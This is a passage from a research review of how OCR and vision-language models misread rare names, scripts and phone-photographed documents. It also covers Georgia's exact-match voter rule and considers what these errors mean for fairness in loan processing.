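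The lists were almost identical up to layer 12, with similarities above 0.999, and then became less similar. By the last layer, the average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for words with look-alike letters and 0.32 for words with random letters. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the look-alikes, but none of the random ones, which don't resemble any real word.

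Of the 20 scrambled words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter whose scrambling had changed the model's internal numbers least. The model restored nearly one in five words in that quarter. It seems that the model tends to write the usual word when the altered one leaves its internal state almost unchanged. But this is a correlation in a single model, and the researchers did not change the internal numbers to test whether this caused rewriting.

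Short words were at greater risk of being rewritten. The model restored between 7.6% and 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that scrambling a longer word disturbs more letters, leaving less of the original for the model to recognise.

How a lender asks for the text may also matter. By the same rough multiplication, Qwen3-VL-4B restored about 1.2% of scrambled words when transcribing whole pages and 4.9% when asked for one highlighted word, which is closer to a request for a surname. The two tasks used different samples of words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

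### From scrambled words to rare names

FaithC4 did not test names separately, and there is reason to expect models to copy real names more accurately than scrambled words. "Sdanartd" is an obvious mistake with one obvious correction, but "Wane" is a real surname that probably appeared in models' training data, and unusual text is less surprising in a box labelled "last name". GPT-4o's perfect score on typed names is consistent with this.

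But a rare name can be closer to a common one than a scrambled word is to its original. Jame and Jane, for example, differ by one letter. If the finding about internal similarity carries over to names, the people most at risk would be those whose names are a letter or two away from a much more common name. A rare name that resembles no common one might be safer.

Length may protect names less than it protected scrambled words, because a long surname can still be one letter away from a more common one. GPT-4o changed the ten-letter surname Douglasson, for example.

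The Greek and Arabic experiment by Karamolegkou and colleagues shows how much vision-language models depend on familiar sequences of letters. Altering characters within words raised the median character error rate by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the five vision-language models, and by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the two traditional systems. Changing only the order of the words raised it by at most 1.7 points for any model. A name field has no sentence around it, so the effect of altering characters seems more relevant to names than the effect of reordering words.

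The researchers caution that the models may just be worse at reading unfamiliar letters and not be correcting them at all. Either problem would be bad for someone with a rare name, but correction is harder to notice because it produces another plausible name.

They also compared the probability each model gave its Greek output with and without the image. When olmOCR-2 replaced one real word with another, the image contributed less to its answer than when it confused similar letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more. So two models can make similar-looking errors for different reasons, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

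*LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because it compares a small vision-language model before and after training that strengthened its language prior. On 50 images of text that wasn't real words, the original model failed on 4 and the retrained model failed on 11, including one where it read "PEAEC" as "peace". Of 50 handwritten items, the retrained model misread 9 that the original had read correctly. It read "soul" as "saul", but it also read "both" as "6.4", so a bias towards real words doesn't explain all 9 errors.

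### How models divide names

Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may have its own token, but the model has to assemble a rarer name from pieces. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example that Emily can be one token and Emilee can be two ("Emi" and "lee").

Researchers checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The researchers then examined 7,469 of the more frequent names, which they could link to a racial or ethnic group with high confidence. Of the names associated with White people, 47.2% were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 46.4% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders and 17.6% for Black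 people.

Some of this difference arises because common and short names are more likely to have their own token. After adjusting for frequency and length, Nayeem and Rafiei found that, compared with White-associated names, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names, 0.47 times as high for Hispanic-associated names and 1.55 times as high for Asian- and Pacific Islander-associated names.

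This could affect transcription, because a model can write "Emily" in one step but needs two correct steps for "Emilee", and after "Emi" it might choose a more common ending. If names split into several pieces are harder to copy, Black and Hispanic applicants would face more errors, while Asian applicants might face no more than White applicants. The study covered only first names, so surnames could show a different pattern.

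Nayeem and Rafiei measured which adjectives a model associated with a name in settings that included a lending decision. They found differences between single-token and multi-token names, even when they matched the names on group, frequency and length. They don't claim that the division into tokens caused the differences, because a name with its own token has probably also appeared more often in the training data. They did not test whether models copy uncommon names correctly.

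There is also evidence that current models can handle rare names well. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred ethnicity as accurately for people whose surnames were missing from the 2010 US Census surname list as for others. The names were already typed, so the study didn't test whether the model could read them from a page, but the result makes it less likely that such models can't tell rare names apart.

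### Newer tests on real documents

Nobody seems to have repeated the lease experiment with a large set of common and rare names in the same handwriting. Newer models read handwritten forms better than a 2024 model did, but they still make many mistakes. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested several on 49 real maternity records from South Africa. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both got about 85% of the fields right, or 78% and 76% respectively when the researchers excluded empty fields. When a model couldn't read a field, it returned a blank, a plausible alternative or an invented value without flagging the problem. The researchers had removed personal details from the forms, so they could not test names.

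Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WildHandBench*, measured how often errors lean towards likely text. They gave 500 handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese, to 18 models and to human readers. They classed an error as prior-driven if a separate language model found the wrong text more probable than the true text, or if the model or person reading the document had added text that wasn't there. The share of errors that were prior-driven ranged from 63% to 91% across the models, compared with 49% for the human readers.

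This comparison overstates how much people differ from models at reading ordinary text. The totals average text, tables and formulas, and the measure classes nearly all of the models' formula errors as prior-driven, partly because of how computers represent formulas. On text alone, 67% of human errors were prior-driven, meaning that people saw what they expected to see, and the models ranged from 52% to 84%.

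People more readily admitted that they couldn't read something. On one hospital note, the human reader put question marks in place of the doctor's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the name from Shi Hong to Yang Peng, replacing a rare surname with one of the most common in China. This is only one example, but a clerk checking the output would notice the question marks and have no reason to doubt the name Yang Peng.

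The best recent evidence on printed names comes from *When Low CER is Not Enough*, which covers 175 mostly typewritten pages from Uruguay's dictatorship. Vision-language models replaced people's names with other people's names, usually where the original was clearly legible, and added names to lists. The researchers had told each model that accepted free instructions not to invent missing text.

The same models were usually more accurate overall. The best model had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional program, so a lender choosing software by overall accuracy would have good reason to prefer that model. The study includes no count of how often names changed and no comparison of rare and common names. It reports that one system, Surya, often read unclear Spanish text as English words. If Surya treats names the same way, it could change even surnames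 that are very common among Spanish speakers.

Archivists have run into similar problems. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, reports that model transcripts of handwritten documents in pilot tests were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. The project kept its 2018 OCR transcripts, even though many had substantial errors. *CHURRO* (2025), which tested models on historical documents, also found frequent errors in proper names. One error changed "Suso" to "Süss", but another changed "Birgittiner" to "Bisittiner", which looks like an ordinary misreading.

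Results are more reassuring for systems in which a language model works from OCR text. In *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), a study of historical German directories, Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted first and last names almost as accurately from text with OCR errors as from correct text, though the published comparison doesn't separate rare names from common ones. In *Enriching Historical Records* (2025), a language model corrected OCR errors, changing the city name "Roterdam" to "Rotterdam". The same change would be wrong for a person whose surname is Roterdam.

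A wrong letter in a name can delay an application or lead to its rejection if the lender compares the name with an identity card or a credit file, even though the applicant's income is unchanged. The stricter the comparison, the more the error matters. Georgia's exact-match rule for voter registration, which was very strict, put applications on hold over small discrepancies.

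## Missed names and Georgia's exact-match voter rule

Before software can copy a person's name into a field, it has to recognise that the words are a name. This is easy on a form with a box labelled "last name", but harder on a bank statement or in a landlord's letter, where an unfamiliar word could name a person, a business or a town. Most tests of name recognition come from privacy research, where software has to find names to black them out and a missed name exposes someone's identity. If a lender's software misses a name, it might leave a field blank or fail to link a payment to the person who sent it.

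### Older tools and people's names

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, tested six programs that predate today's language models. They put 123 first names typical of Black, White, Hispanic and Muslim men and women into the same sentences, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash." The small version of spaCy, a free language-processing library, recognised White men's names 77% of the time and Black women's names 30%.

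The training data may explain part of such gaps. The researchers trained three of the models on a standard collection of 1996 news reports, which contained 148 mentions of the White men's names on their list and none of the Black women's. One of the three recognised Black women's names 70% of the time and White men's 96%, even though it used word data that its developers had adjusted to remove racial and gender bias. But another of the three, which built up each word from its letters, recognised Black women's names 89% of the time. Its rates for the eight groups ranged from 81% to 93%, and the highest was for Muslim men.

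Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested privacy tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on 32 sentences from customer-service chats. One of their lists of first names came from US mortgage applications, where applicants had stated their own race. The researchers matched the groups by how common the names were, which required two separate comparisons:

| Names associated with | Missed by Amazon | Missed by Google | Missed by Microsoft |
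|---|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | | |
| Black people | 20.0% | 18.1% | 29.5% |
| Hispanic people | 28.4% | 12.4% | 24.7% |
| White people | 21.3% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| *Second comparison* | | | |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White people | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |

All three tools missed Asian names more often than White ones, although Microsoft's gap was not statistically significant. The results varied by tool for Black names, and the list had only 20 Black names. On a larger list of names from New York City birth records, Google's tool missed 63% of Black girls' names and 25% of White boys' names.

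The Asian names that the tools missed most often were nearly all two letters long, such as In, Do and So. The tools also missed 42% of names with another meaning in English, compared with 24% of other names. Neither length nor a second meaning explains the whole gap, because the tools missed Asian names more often than White names of the same length, and missed Blessing more often than Joy. Full names were easier for the tools, which missed 7% to 13% of the names of members of Congress, but 12% to 23% for the 16 Asian American and Pacific Islander members.

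A tool can be accurate overall and still have a large gap between racial groups. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 100 templates based on hospital records, filled in with names from 16 sets that differed by race, gender, popularity and decade. Flair found 97% of the names, and its rates for the four racial groups differed from its overall rate by an average of 0.6 percentage points. NeuroNER found 94%, but its rates for the groups differed by an average of 4.5 points. On average, the nine tools found very rare White names more often than more common Asian names.

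The researchers then retrained NeuroNER on clinical notes. When they filled the notes with names from all 16 sets, NeuroNER found 98% of a new set of names, and the average racial difference fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. When they filled the same notes with only the most popular American names, it found 87%, and the difference rose to 6.5 points. A developer who trains software on sample documents containing mostly common American names could therefore make it worse for people with other names.

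### Language models and unusual names

Language models recognise almost all common names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 popular American first names. Eleven of the models found at least 96% of the names. Newer versions have since overtaken all 12 models.

The researchers also collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One was the surname Adomite (the mineral is adamite). They put each name into short passages that would make sense about either a person or a thing. The models found between 59% and 87% of these names, but GPT-5 found only 12% of the mineral-like ones.

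Flair, the older tool that did well on hospital records, found 83% of the names, and nine of the 12 language models found fewer. So a company that replaces an older tool with a language model won't necessarily serve people with unusual names any better.

The test was deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. When the researchers warned Gemini 2.5 Flash that odd-looking words might be names and gave it one example, its score rose from 78% to 95%. But they wrote the warning knowing what the test contained, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

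Pham and colleagues grouped names by what they resemble, not by race, so their results don't show whether language models have narrowed the racial gaps in the older tools. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) compared names by race, but it tested preference rather than recognition by asking six models to choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. The models favoured popular names and White names, although race had the weakest effect of the four characteristics studied. These preferences could affect a model's guess at an illegible name, but they don't show that models overlook names they can read.

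### Place names by region and income

For place names, there is a direct comparison of older tools and language models. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, used 467 English-language reports on humanitarian crises, which contained about 8,000 place names. The table gives the share of places that each system missed:

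| System | Asia | Africa | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, medium version | 28% | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| spaCy, newer version | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, returning a list | 15% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, marking up the text | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-5, marking up the text | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-5 almost eliminated the gap. It also missed only 1% or 2% of places at every level of national income, while the medium version of spaCy missed 26% in low-income countries and 7% in high-income ones. The European figures are less reliable because fewer than 2% of the places were in Europe.

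The two GPT-4o rows show that the output format a developer asks for can matter as much as the model. In one version, GPT-4o returned a list of places in JSON, a common format for structured data. In the other, it copied out the text and marked each place. It missed far fewer places when copying, though it also marked more things that weren't places. The researchers gave it shorter passages in the copying version, which may account for some of the improvement. Extraction software usually uses something closer to the list.

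The next step was to find each place on a map. On a sample of 969 place names, Cafferata and colleagues compared an older program that followed fixed rules with a language model that could search a database of places. They counted an answer as wrong if it was more than 161 km off:

| Location of the place | Fixed rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34% | 25% |
| Asia | 43% | 24% |
| Americas | 44% | 6% |
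| Europe | 58% | 0% |
| Low-income countries | 30% | 25% |
| High-income countries | 65% | 7% |

The language model made fewer errors than the old program in every group, but the gap between the best and worst continents rose from 24 points to 25. The gap between income levels fell from 35 points to 18, which the researchers present as more even performance. But low-income countries went from having the lowest error rate of any income level under the old program to having the highest under the language model.

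The researchers warn that the language model inherits any biases in the database it searches. Software can therefore read a name correctly and still fail to find the matching record. This can also happen when a lender compares an applicant's name or address with a credit file.

### How Georgia checked voter applications

Georgia's exact-match rule shows what can happen when a government makes such a comparison very strict. The main source is *Opinion and Memorandum of Decision* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's ruling in *Fair Fight Action v. Raffensperger*. The Help America Vote Act, a 2002 federal law, required states to check new voters' details against driver's licence or Social Security records, and Georgia added its own requirement that the details match exactly.

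When someone registered on paper, county staff typed the details into the state's voter database. The state's licensing department then compared them with its own records. It checked the licence number, the date of birth, the first 20 characters of the surname and, if the applicant had given them, the last four digits of the Social Security number. It also compared up to 20 characters of the first name, but some time after 2017 the state reduced this to the first initial. If the applicant gave no licence number, the details went to the Social Security Administration.

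A hyphen, an apostrophe, two swapped letters or a nickname could cause a mismatch. The Secretary of State's office, which oversees elections, acknowledged that messy handwriting or "a clerk committing a typing error" could also cause one.

Until 2019, the state put anyone who failed the check in "pending" status. These applicants were not on the active voter list, received no card telling them where to vote, and could drop off the rolls altogether if they didn't resolve the problem. They could still vote, though a poll worker might first have to call a manager to update their record. In 2018, the Secretary of State's office reviewed the pending applications and found that about 70% of the applicants were Black.

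A law that the governor signed in April 2019, known as HB 316, softened the rule. Applicants who fail the identity check now become registered voters, but with a flag on their record. They have to show identification by the time they first vote, and they can use a utility bill, bank statement or paycheck instead of photo ID. In January 2020, 60,477 voters had the flag:

| Group | Share of all flagged voters | Share of the group's registered voters with a flag |
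|---|---|---|
| Black | 69.4% | 2.03% |
| Hispanic | 5.7% | 1.50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.3% | 1.19% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 11.4% | 0.19% |

A Black voter was almost 11 times as likely as a White voter to have a flag. These figures don't show how many flags came from typing errors, or whether clerks mistyped Black applicants' details more often. People who registered through the licensing department matched its records automatically, so the check mainly affected those who registered in other ways. If Black applicants used those other ways more often, they would have had more flags even with equally accurate typing for everyone. The plaintiffs' statistical expert, Dr Mayer, also found differences between counties that race could not explain, and suggested that local offices handled applications differently.

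### The 2022 ruling

Fair Fight Action, a voting-rights group allied with the Democratic politician Stacey Abrams, sued days after the 2018 election, as Niesse (2022) reported. The plaintiffs argued that errors were more likely to cause mismatches for voters of colour and naturalised citizens, according to Democracy Docket's *Georgia Judge Upholds Voting Practices Challenged by Fair Fight and Others*. The state justified the identity check by saying that it made registering under invented names harder and that the flag showed poll workers which new voters could use the wider range of identification.

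On 30 September 2022, Judge Steve Jones ruled for the state on every claim. He found that the flag placed little burden on voters because the plaintiffs had produced no one whose vote it had prevented or delayed. One witness, Carlos del Rio, described trouble at the polls in November 2018, presumably because the voter list and his licence spelled his surname differently. The judge did not count this against the flag because it happened before the 2019 law. His ruling on the identity check therefore mostly concerns the softened rule, not the one that had held up applications in 2018.

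He also considered the racial difference too small to break the Voting Rights Act. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a policy that works for at least 98% of voters in every group is unlikely to make voting unequally open. Georgia's check left 97.97% of Black voters without a flag, and he treated that as close enough. The figure for White voters was 99.81%, which gives a ratio of 0.98. As with the invented lender, comparing pass rates makes the system look nearly equal and hides a large difference in failure rates. The Supreme Court had warned that dividing one small percentage by another can exaggerate a gap, but comparing failure rates is more useful for finding out whom the errors affect.

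The constitutional claims of race discrimination required proof that the state intended to discriminate. The judge accepted that officials knew about the disparity and that less discriminatory methods existed, and he counted both points in the plaintiffs' favour. He found the rest of the evidence neutral or favourable to the state.

Fair Fight Action (2022) said its case had led to many improvements for voters despite the result. The state's former elections director linked the 2019 law to an injunction in a separate lawsuit.

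### Exact and tolerant matching

Dr Mayer testified that the most common alternative to exact matching allows a few characters to differ between two records of the same person. One such method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. Jame and Jane are one change apart, and so are a double surname with a hyphen and the same surname with a space.

Both methods can treat names unequally. If software had an independent 0.5% chance of misreading each character, an exact match would fail for 3.0% of six-letter surnames (1 − 0.995⁶) and 8.6% of 18-character surnames (1 − 0.995¹⁸). This would put people with long double surnames at a disadvantage.

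A rule that tolerates some errors can instead put short names at a disadvantage. If a lender accepts names when at least 80% of the letters agree, one wrong letter in Douglasson passes, but one wrong letter in Liu fails. Allowing one change in any name would let the misread Liu pass, but the lender would then also accept Lin, Li or Lu as Liu. The lender can reduce this risk by requiring another detail, such as the date of birth, to match exactly. Georgia's switch to first initials worked similarly. A typing error later in the first name no longer mattered, but the other details still had to match.

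Tolerant matching can also harm people when a match counts against them. Georgia used looser comparisons to look for registered voters with felony convictions, and left county staff to decide whether two records belonged to the same person. The loosest comparison required only the same surname, birth date, race and gender. In 2017, the state dropped another comparison, based on birth date and part of the Social Security number, because it produced "too many false positives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia identified four voters who had lost their registrations because of mistaken felony records.

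A lender may wrongly delay an applicant if it uses a strict rule to compare her name with her identity card, or a loose rule to compare it with a list of people under government sanctions. Pham and colleagues mention that major credit bureaus have marked people's files because their names resembled names on such a list.

### From voter records to loan files

If software reads the name Wane as Wayne on a lease, and the lender requires an exact match with an identity card, that one-letter error can delay the application or get it rejected. A clerk's typing error could similarly delay a Georgia voter's registration.

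A clerk who mistypes a name will probably type it correctly the next time, but a model may repeat its mistake, so submitting the same document again might not help.

Georgia's voter applicants also had a clearer way to fix the problem than refused loan applicants, who may get only a stock reason. Under the 2019 law, the voter applicants were already registered and received a letter explaining what identification to bring.

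Unlike a misread income, a name mismatch shows the lender that something is wrong, so someone can recheck the document and correct the field. But rechecking the document doesn't help when the error is in the record it's compared against. Georgia also checked citizenship against its licensing records, which could still list people as noncitizens after they had naturalised. In 2021, the state checked the voters whose registrations were pending for this reason against a federal immigration database and confirmed that 63% were citizens.

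## Page-reading accuracy across languages and phone photographs

Two loan applicants with the same income may document it differently. One submits a PDF bank statement in English, and the other submits a phone photograph of a paper statement in Arabic. If the software reads the photograph less accurately, the second applicant is more likely to have a wrong value in her file, regardless of her name.

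*MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately, and took three photographs of each page, for a total of 3,400 images including the digital pages. They printed the pages or displayed them on a screen, then photographed them indoors and outdoors. The photographs include bent and crumpled paper, odd angles, glare, blur and shadows. Every photograph has a digital version with the same text, so a lower score on the photographs can't come from harder documents.

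### How the scoring works

For ordinary text, the score is

1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text),

where the edits are single-character changes, as in tolerant name matching. If a page has 200 characters and the software gets ten of them wrong, the score is 0.95. Li and colleagues scored the order in which the software read the parts of the page in the same way. For tables, they compared the arrangement of the cells as well as their contents. They averaged these scores within each page, then across pages, and reported the result on a 100-point scale.

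A model that reads every word but mixes up two columns still loses points, so the result is not the share of characters read correctly. The scoring excludes headers and footers, where a bank statement may show the account number or the dates it covers.

### Results for 23 systems

On average, the 23 systems scored 17.8 points lower on photographs than on digital pages, and 14.0 points lower on non-Latin scripts than on Latin ones. The paper gives both figures as percentages, but they are differences in points. The averages conceal a wide range:

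| System | Digital pages | Photographs | Latin scripts | Non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| dots.mocr (document specialist) | 90.5 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 79.2 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (document specialist) | 80.7 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 48.9 |

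Kimi, Claude and ChatGPT were within a point of each other on digital pages but 12 points apart on photographs. A lender that tested them only on downloaded PDFs would have had little reason to prefer one. A model can also lose much more accuracy on photographs than on non-Latin scripts, as DeepSeek-OCR did (38.5 points versus 5.6).

Some faults in a photograph lower accuracy more than others. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) gives results from another test, with 1,355 English and Chinese pages in five conditions. GPT-5.2 scored 84.4 on scans, 80.9 on pages in uneven light, 76.3 on warped pages and 75.0 on tilted ones. Applicants could avoid some of this loss if lenders told them to flatten the page and hold the phone straight.

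### Errors in particular languages

Some of the errors Li and colleagues describe could affect names. In Hindi, models tended to keep the main letters and drop the vowel marks, and one model misspelled the name Arvind this way. In Russian, they replaced Cyrillic letters with Latin letters that look identical. A clerk comparing the name with an identity card would see no difference, but a computer checking for an exact match would reject it because the characters are different. Models also added spaces inside Thai words and read two-column Arabic pages from left to right, and one wrote Vietnamese text as Chinese.

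The scores for individual languages are harder to interpret than the photograph results because the pages in each language are different documents, with only about 50 originals per language. Gemini-3-Pro scored 82.7 on French pages and 90.6 on English ones. The lower French score must come largely from something other than the language, such as tables, layout or the photographs, because Gemini's error rate on plain blocks of text was lower in French (2.6%) than in English (4.1%). Li and colleagues measured this on 200 blocks per language, cut from the digital pages.

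Other models do seem to have trouble with the letters themselves. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small document specialist, had an error rate of 1.9% on the English blocks, 22.4% on Hindi, 26.2% on Arabic and 33.0% on Thai. Gemini's error rate on Spanish blocks was 8.2%, twice its rate for English, and most of the other models also did worse on Spanish than on English. There are too few documents to tell whether the language or the particular pages caused this.

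A larger test suggests that differences between languages don't come only from researchers' choice of pages. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, gave 45 models 13 kinds of task in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The gap between the strongest and weakest language did not close as models grew, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the documents' subject matter. All five languages use the Latin alphabet, so a lender can't assume that a model will read a language accurately just because it uses that alphabet.

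### How quickly the gaps have narrowed

Newer models have much smaller gaps on MDPBench. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), a September report on a family of document-reading models, includes scores for the successors to ChatGPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5. In October, Xia and colleagues published scores for OvisOCR3 and its predecessor.

| Older and newer model | Points lost on photographs | Points lost on non-Latin scripts |
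|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.6, then 4.6 | 14.1, then 2.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K3 | 10.0, then 9.6 | 8.7, then 5.5 |
| OvisOCR2 and OvisOCR3 | 19.6, then 5.6 | 23.7, then 1.5 |

OvisOCR3 nearly closed its gap between Latin and other scripts by improving on both, from 80.1 to 89.5 on Latin scripts and from 56.4 to 88.0 on the others. It has only 0.8 billion parameters, so a lender wouldn't need an expensive model to get these results. Kimi-K3 improved overall but still lost almost as many points on photographs as its predecessor did.

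Work on Thai suggests that training data matters more than size. In *Typhoon OCR 2*, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) further trained two existing models on about 420,000 examples, of which 35% were mainly Thai. The larger model's score on MDPBench's Thai pages rose from 61.0 to 80.7, overtaking its English score, which rose from 74.4 to 78.0. The smaller model, OvisOCR2, rose from 14.7 to 76.8 on Thai and fell from 79.9 to 76.8 on English. A company that sells extraction software could presumably do the same for any language with enough documents to train on.

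The exact size of the 1.5-point gap is uncertain. OvisOCR3's scores come from its developers and cover only the 2,720 public images. Li and colleagues kept the other 680 private because developers might tune their models to the public ones. Scores also depend on how a laboratory runs the test. Li and colleagues measured 87.4 for dots.mocr on English pages, while Nonesung and colleagues measured 78.7. Comparisons within one report are more reliable, and they still show a large improvement from OvisOCR2 to OvisOCR3. On another benchmark, PureDocBench, OvisOCR3 lost 7.8 points when the pages were real recaptures instead of clean files, while OvisOCR2 lost 15.0.

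A lender's customers benefit only if the lender uses one of the newer models. A lender that installed its software in early 2026 and hasn't updated it may still have the older models' gaps in accuracy.

### Less common scripts

MDPBench's eight non-Latin categories include some of the world's most widely used writing systems. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 158 scripts. The test images showed real sentences, or single words where a script had little text online, in standard fonts. An answer counted as nearly perfect if at most 5% of the characters were wrong.

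| Scripts | Best system | Average of 14 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Nine others common online, such as Arabic and Thai | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| Remaining 148 | 7.7% | 2.3% |

The last row overstates the problem for today's applicants. It counts all 148 scripts equally, and although tens of millions of people use scripts such as Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, the 148 also include Linear B, which went out of use more than 3,000 years ago. The test, from April 2026, also leaves out the strongest current models. But its clean sentences in standard fonts are easier to read than a photographed form, so a system that fails the test is unlikely to read a real document in the same script.

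Most failures produced readable text. Averaged over the scripts, 68.4% of answers were in the wrong script, 13.1% were meaningless strings, 6.0% were blank and only 12.5% were in the right script. A model shown Gujarati might answer in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and one shown Thaana, the script of the Maldives, might answer in Arabic. A lender's format check could accept either as a name. Kargaran and colleagues found these errors with a program that identifies scripts, and a lender that knows what script to expect could do the same. One model, dots.ocr, left 42.1% of its answers blank, which is more useful to a lender than text in the wrong script.

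The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and a list of the characters in each image, but this made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts they tried. The largest gain was for Chinese characters, where the share of nearly perfect answers rose by more than 20 percentage points. Without the list, GPT-4.1 tended to replace rare characters with common ones that looked similar. This resembles the rewriting of uncommon names, and a lender can't fix it with a list because it doesn't know which characters are in a name until it has read the name.

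*MORE* (2026) uses real documents and covers 149 languages, with at most ten pages each. It leaves out English and Chinese, which other benchmarks already cover. On text alone, the top system, HunyuanOCR, scored 97.5 on languages in Latin script, 90.0 on Cyrillic, 80.2 on Arabic and 63.1 on scripts of Indian origin, a group that includes Lao. Tables were harder, and on Punjabi tables the best of seven systems scored 41.7 and three scored zero. The benchmark has only 94 tables across all languages, so the Punjabi result may depend on very few.

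These text scores are for passages that people had already located on the page. When HunyuanOCR had to find the text itself, its overall score for text, tables and other elements fell from 92.4 to 76.1, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The researchers work for Tencent, which makes HunyuanOCR. They also used it to draft some of the correct answers for tables, which may have helped its table scores even though people checked the drafts.

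### From a page score to an income field

A decision rule uses only a few values from a page, and one of them can be wrong even when the page's text score is almost perfect. *PolyOCR-Venus* gives the example of a model that reads 18,650 as 18,350 in a 1,000-character financial document. The text score is 0.999 because only one character is wrong. As with the misread pay stub, that one digit could cause a false denial.

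Average page scores can also miss invented content. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page where one system added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document. An older scoring method gave this result 98.6 out of 100, the same score it gave a correct reading. The new benchmark, which is meant to deduct at least ten points for an error that could mislead a reader, gave it 58.7.

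The documents in ParseBench-2 are closer to what a lender handles than those in MDPBench, which include academic papers, newspapers, textbooks and comics. ParseBench-2 has financial statements and 500 pages of government forms from 30 countries. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.7 on text and 94.1 on tables, but 77.8 on forms. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first overall, and they chose the scoring penalties. Even so, that product also had its lowest score on forms, at 81.8.

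Gabburo and colleagues compared how well models transcribe pages with how well they do other tasks. Models that were better at one task tended to be better at the others, with an average correlation of 0.66 between tasks. After the researchers adjusted for each model's overall quality, the average fell to 0.09. Models that were unusually good at transcription for their overall quality tended to be worse at picking out information by its meaning. A lender choosing between two models of similar overall quality therefore can't assume that the one with the higher transcription score will fill in fields more accurately.

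In its own results, OvisOCR3 scored 88.8 on MDPBench but 77.7 on extracting fields from 644 images of business documents. The second score gives partial credit for nearly correct values, so the share of completely correct fields could be even lower.

### Who sends photographs

A model that reads photographs less accurately affects two groups differently only if one group sends more photographs or worse ones. Suppose 20% of group A's pages and 60% of group B's are photographs, and the photographs are equally good. Group B's average page score would then be 9.0 points lower than group A's with ChatGPT-5.2 (0.40 × 22.6) and 1.8 points lower with GPT-5.6-Sol (0.40 × 4.6).

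The 20% and 60% are invented, and MDPBench provides no real figures to replace them, because Li and colleagues took all the photographs themselves. People probably send more photographs if their employers give them paper pay stubs or if they don't use online banking. They may also have older phones, which gave worse results in the test with handwritten leases. Whether these people disproportionately belong to a protected group depends on the lender and its market.

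A lender can use the files its applicants upload to compare how often each group sends phone photographs and how often the software misreads them. Phone photographs usually arrive as image files, while downloaded bank statements are usually PDFs or, less often, data files such as CSV. A scanning app can put a photograph inside a PDF, but software can usually detect this by checking whether the PDF contains selectable text.

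### Document language and national origin

A document's language doesn't reliably show where its owner comes from. A nurse who moved from Thailand to Ohio gets her pay stubs and W-2 in English, so a model that can't read Thai would read them as well as anyone else's, except perhaps for her name. An engineer born in Ohio who spent last year working in Munich may have to send payslips in German. An applicant from Jamaica may have foreign documents entirely in English, and documents in Arabic can come from any of about twenty countries.

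The 14-point gap is between scripts, so the gap between national-origin groups may be different. To estimate it, a lender would need to know how often each group sends documents in each language. The gap between groups might be close to zero for a US lender whose applicants nearly all have American pay stubs and bank statements. It could be much larger for a lender that serves recent arrivals and accepts foreign income records.

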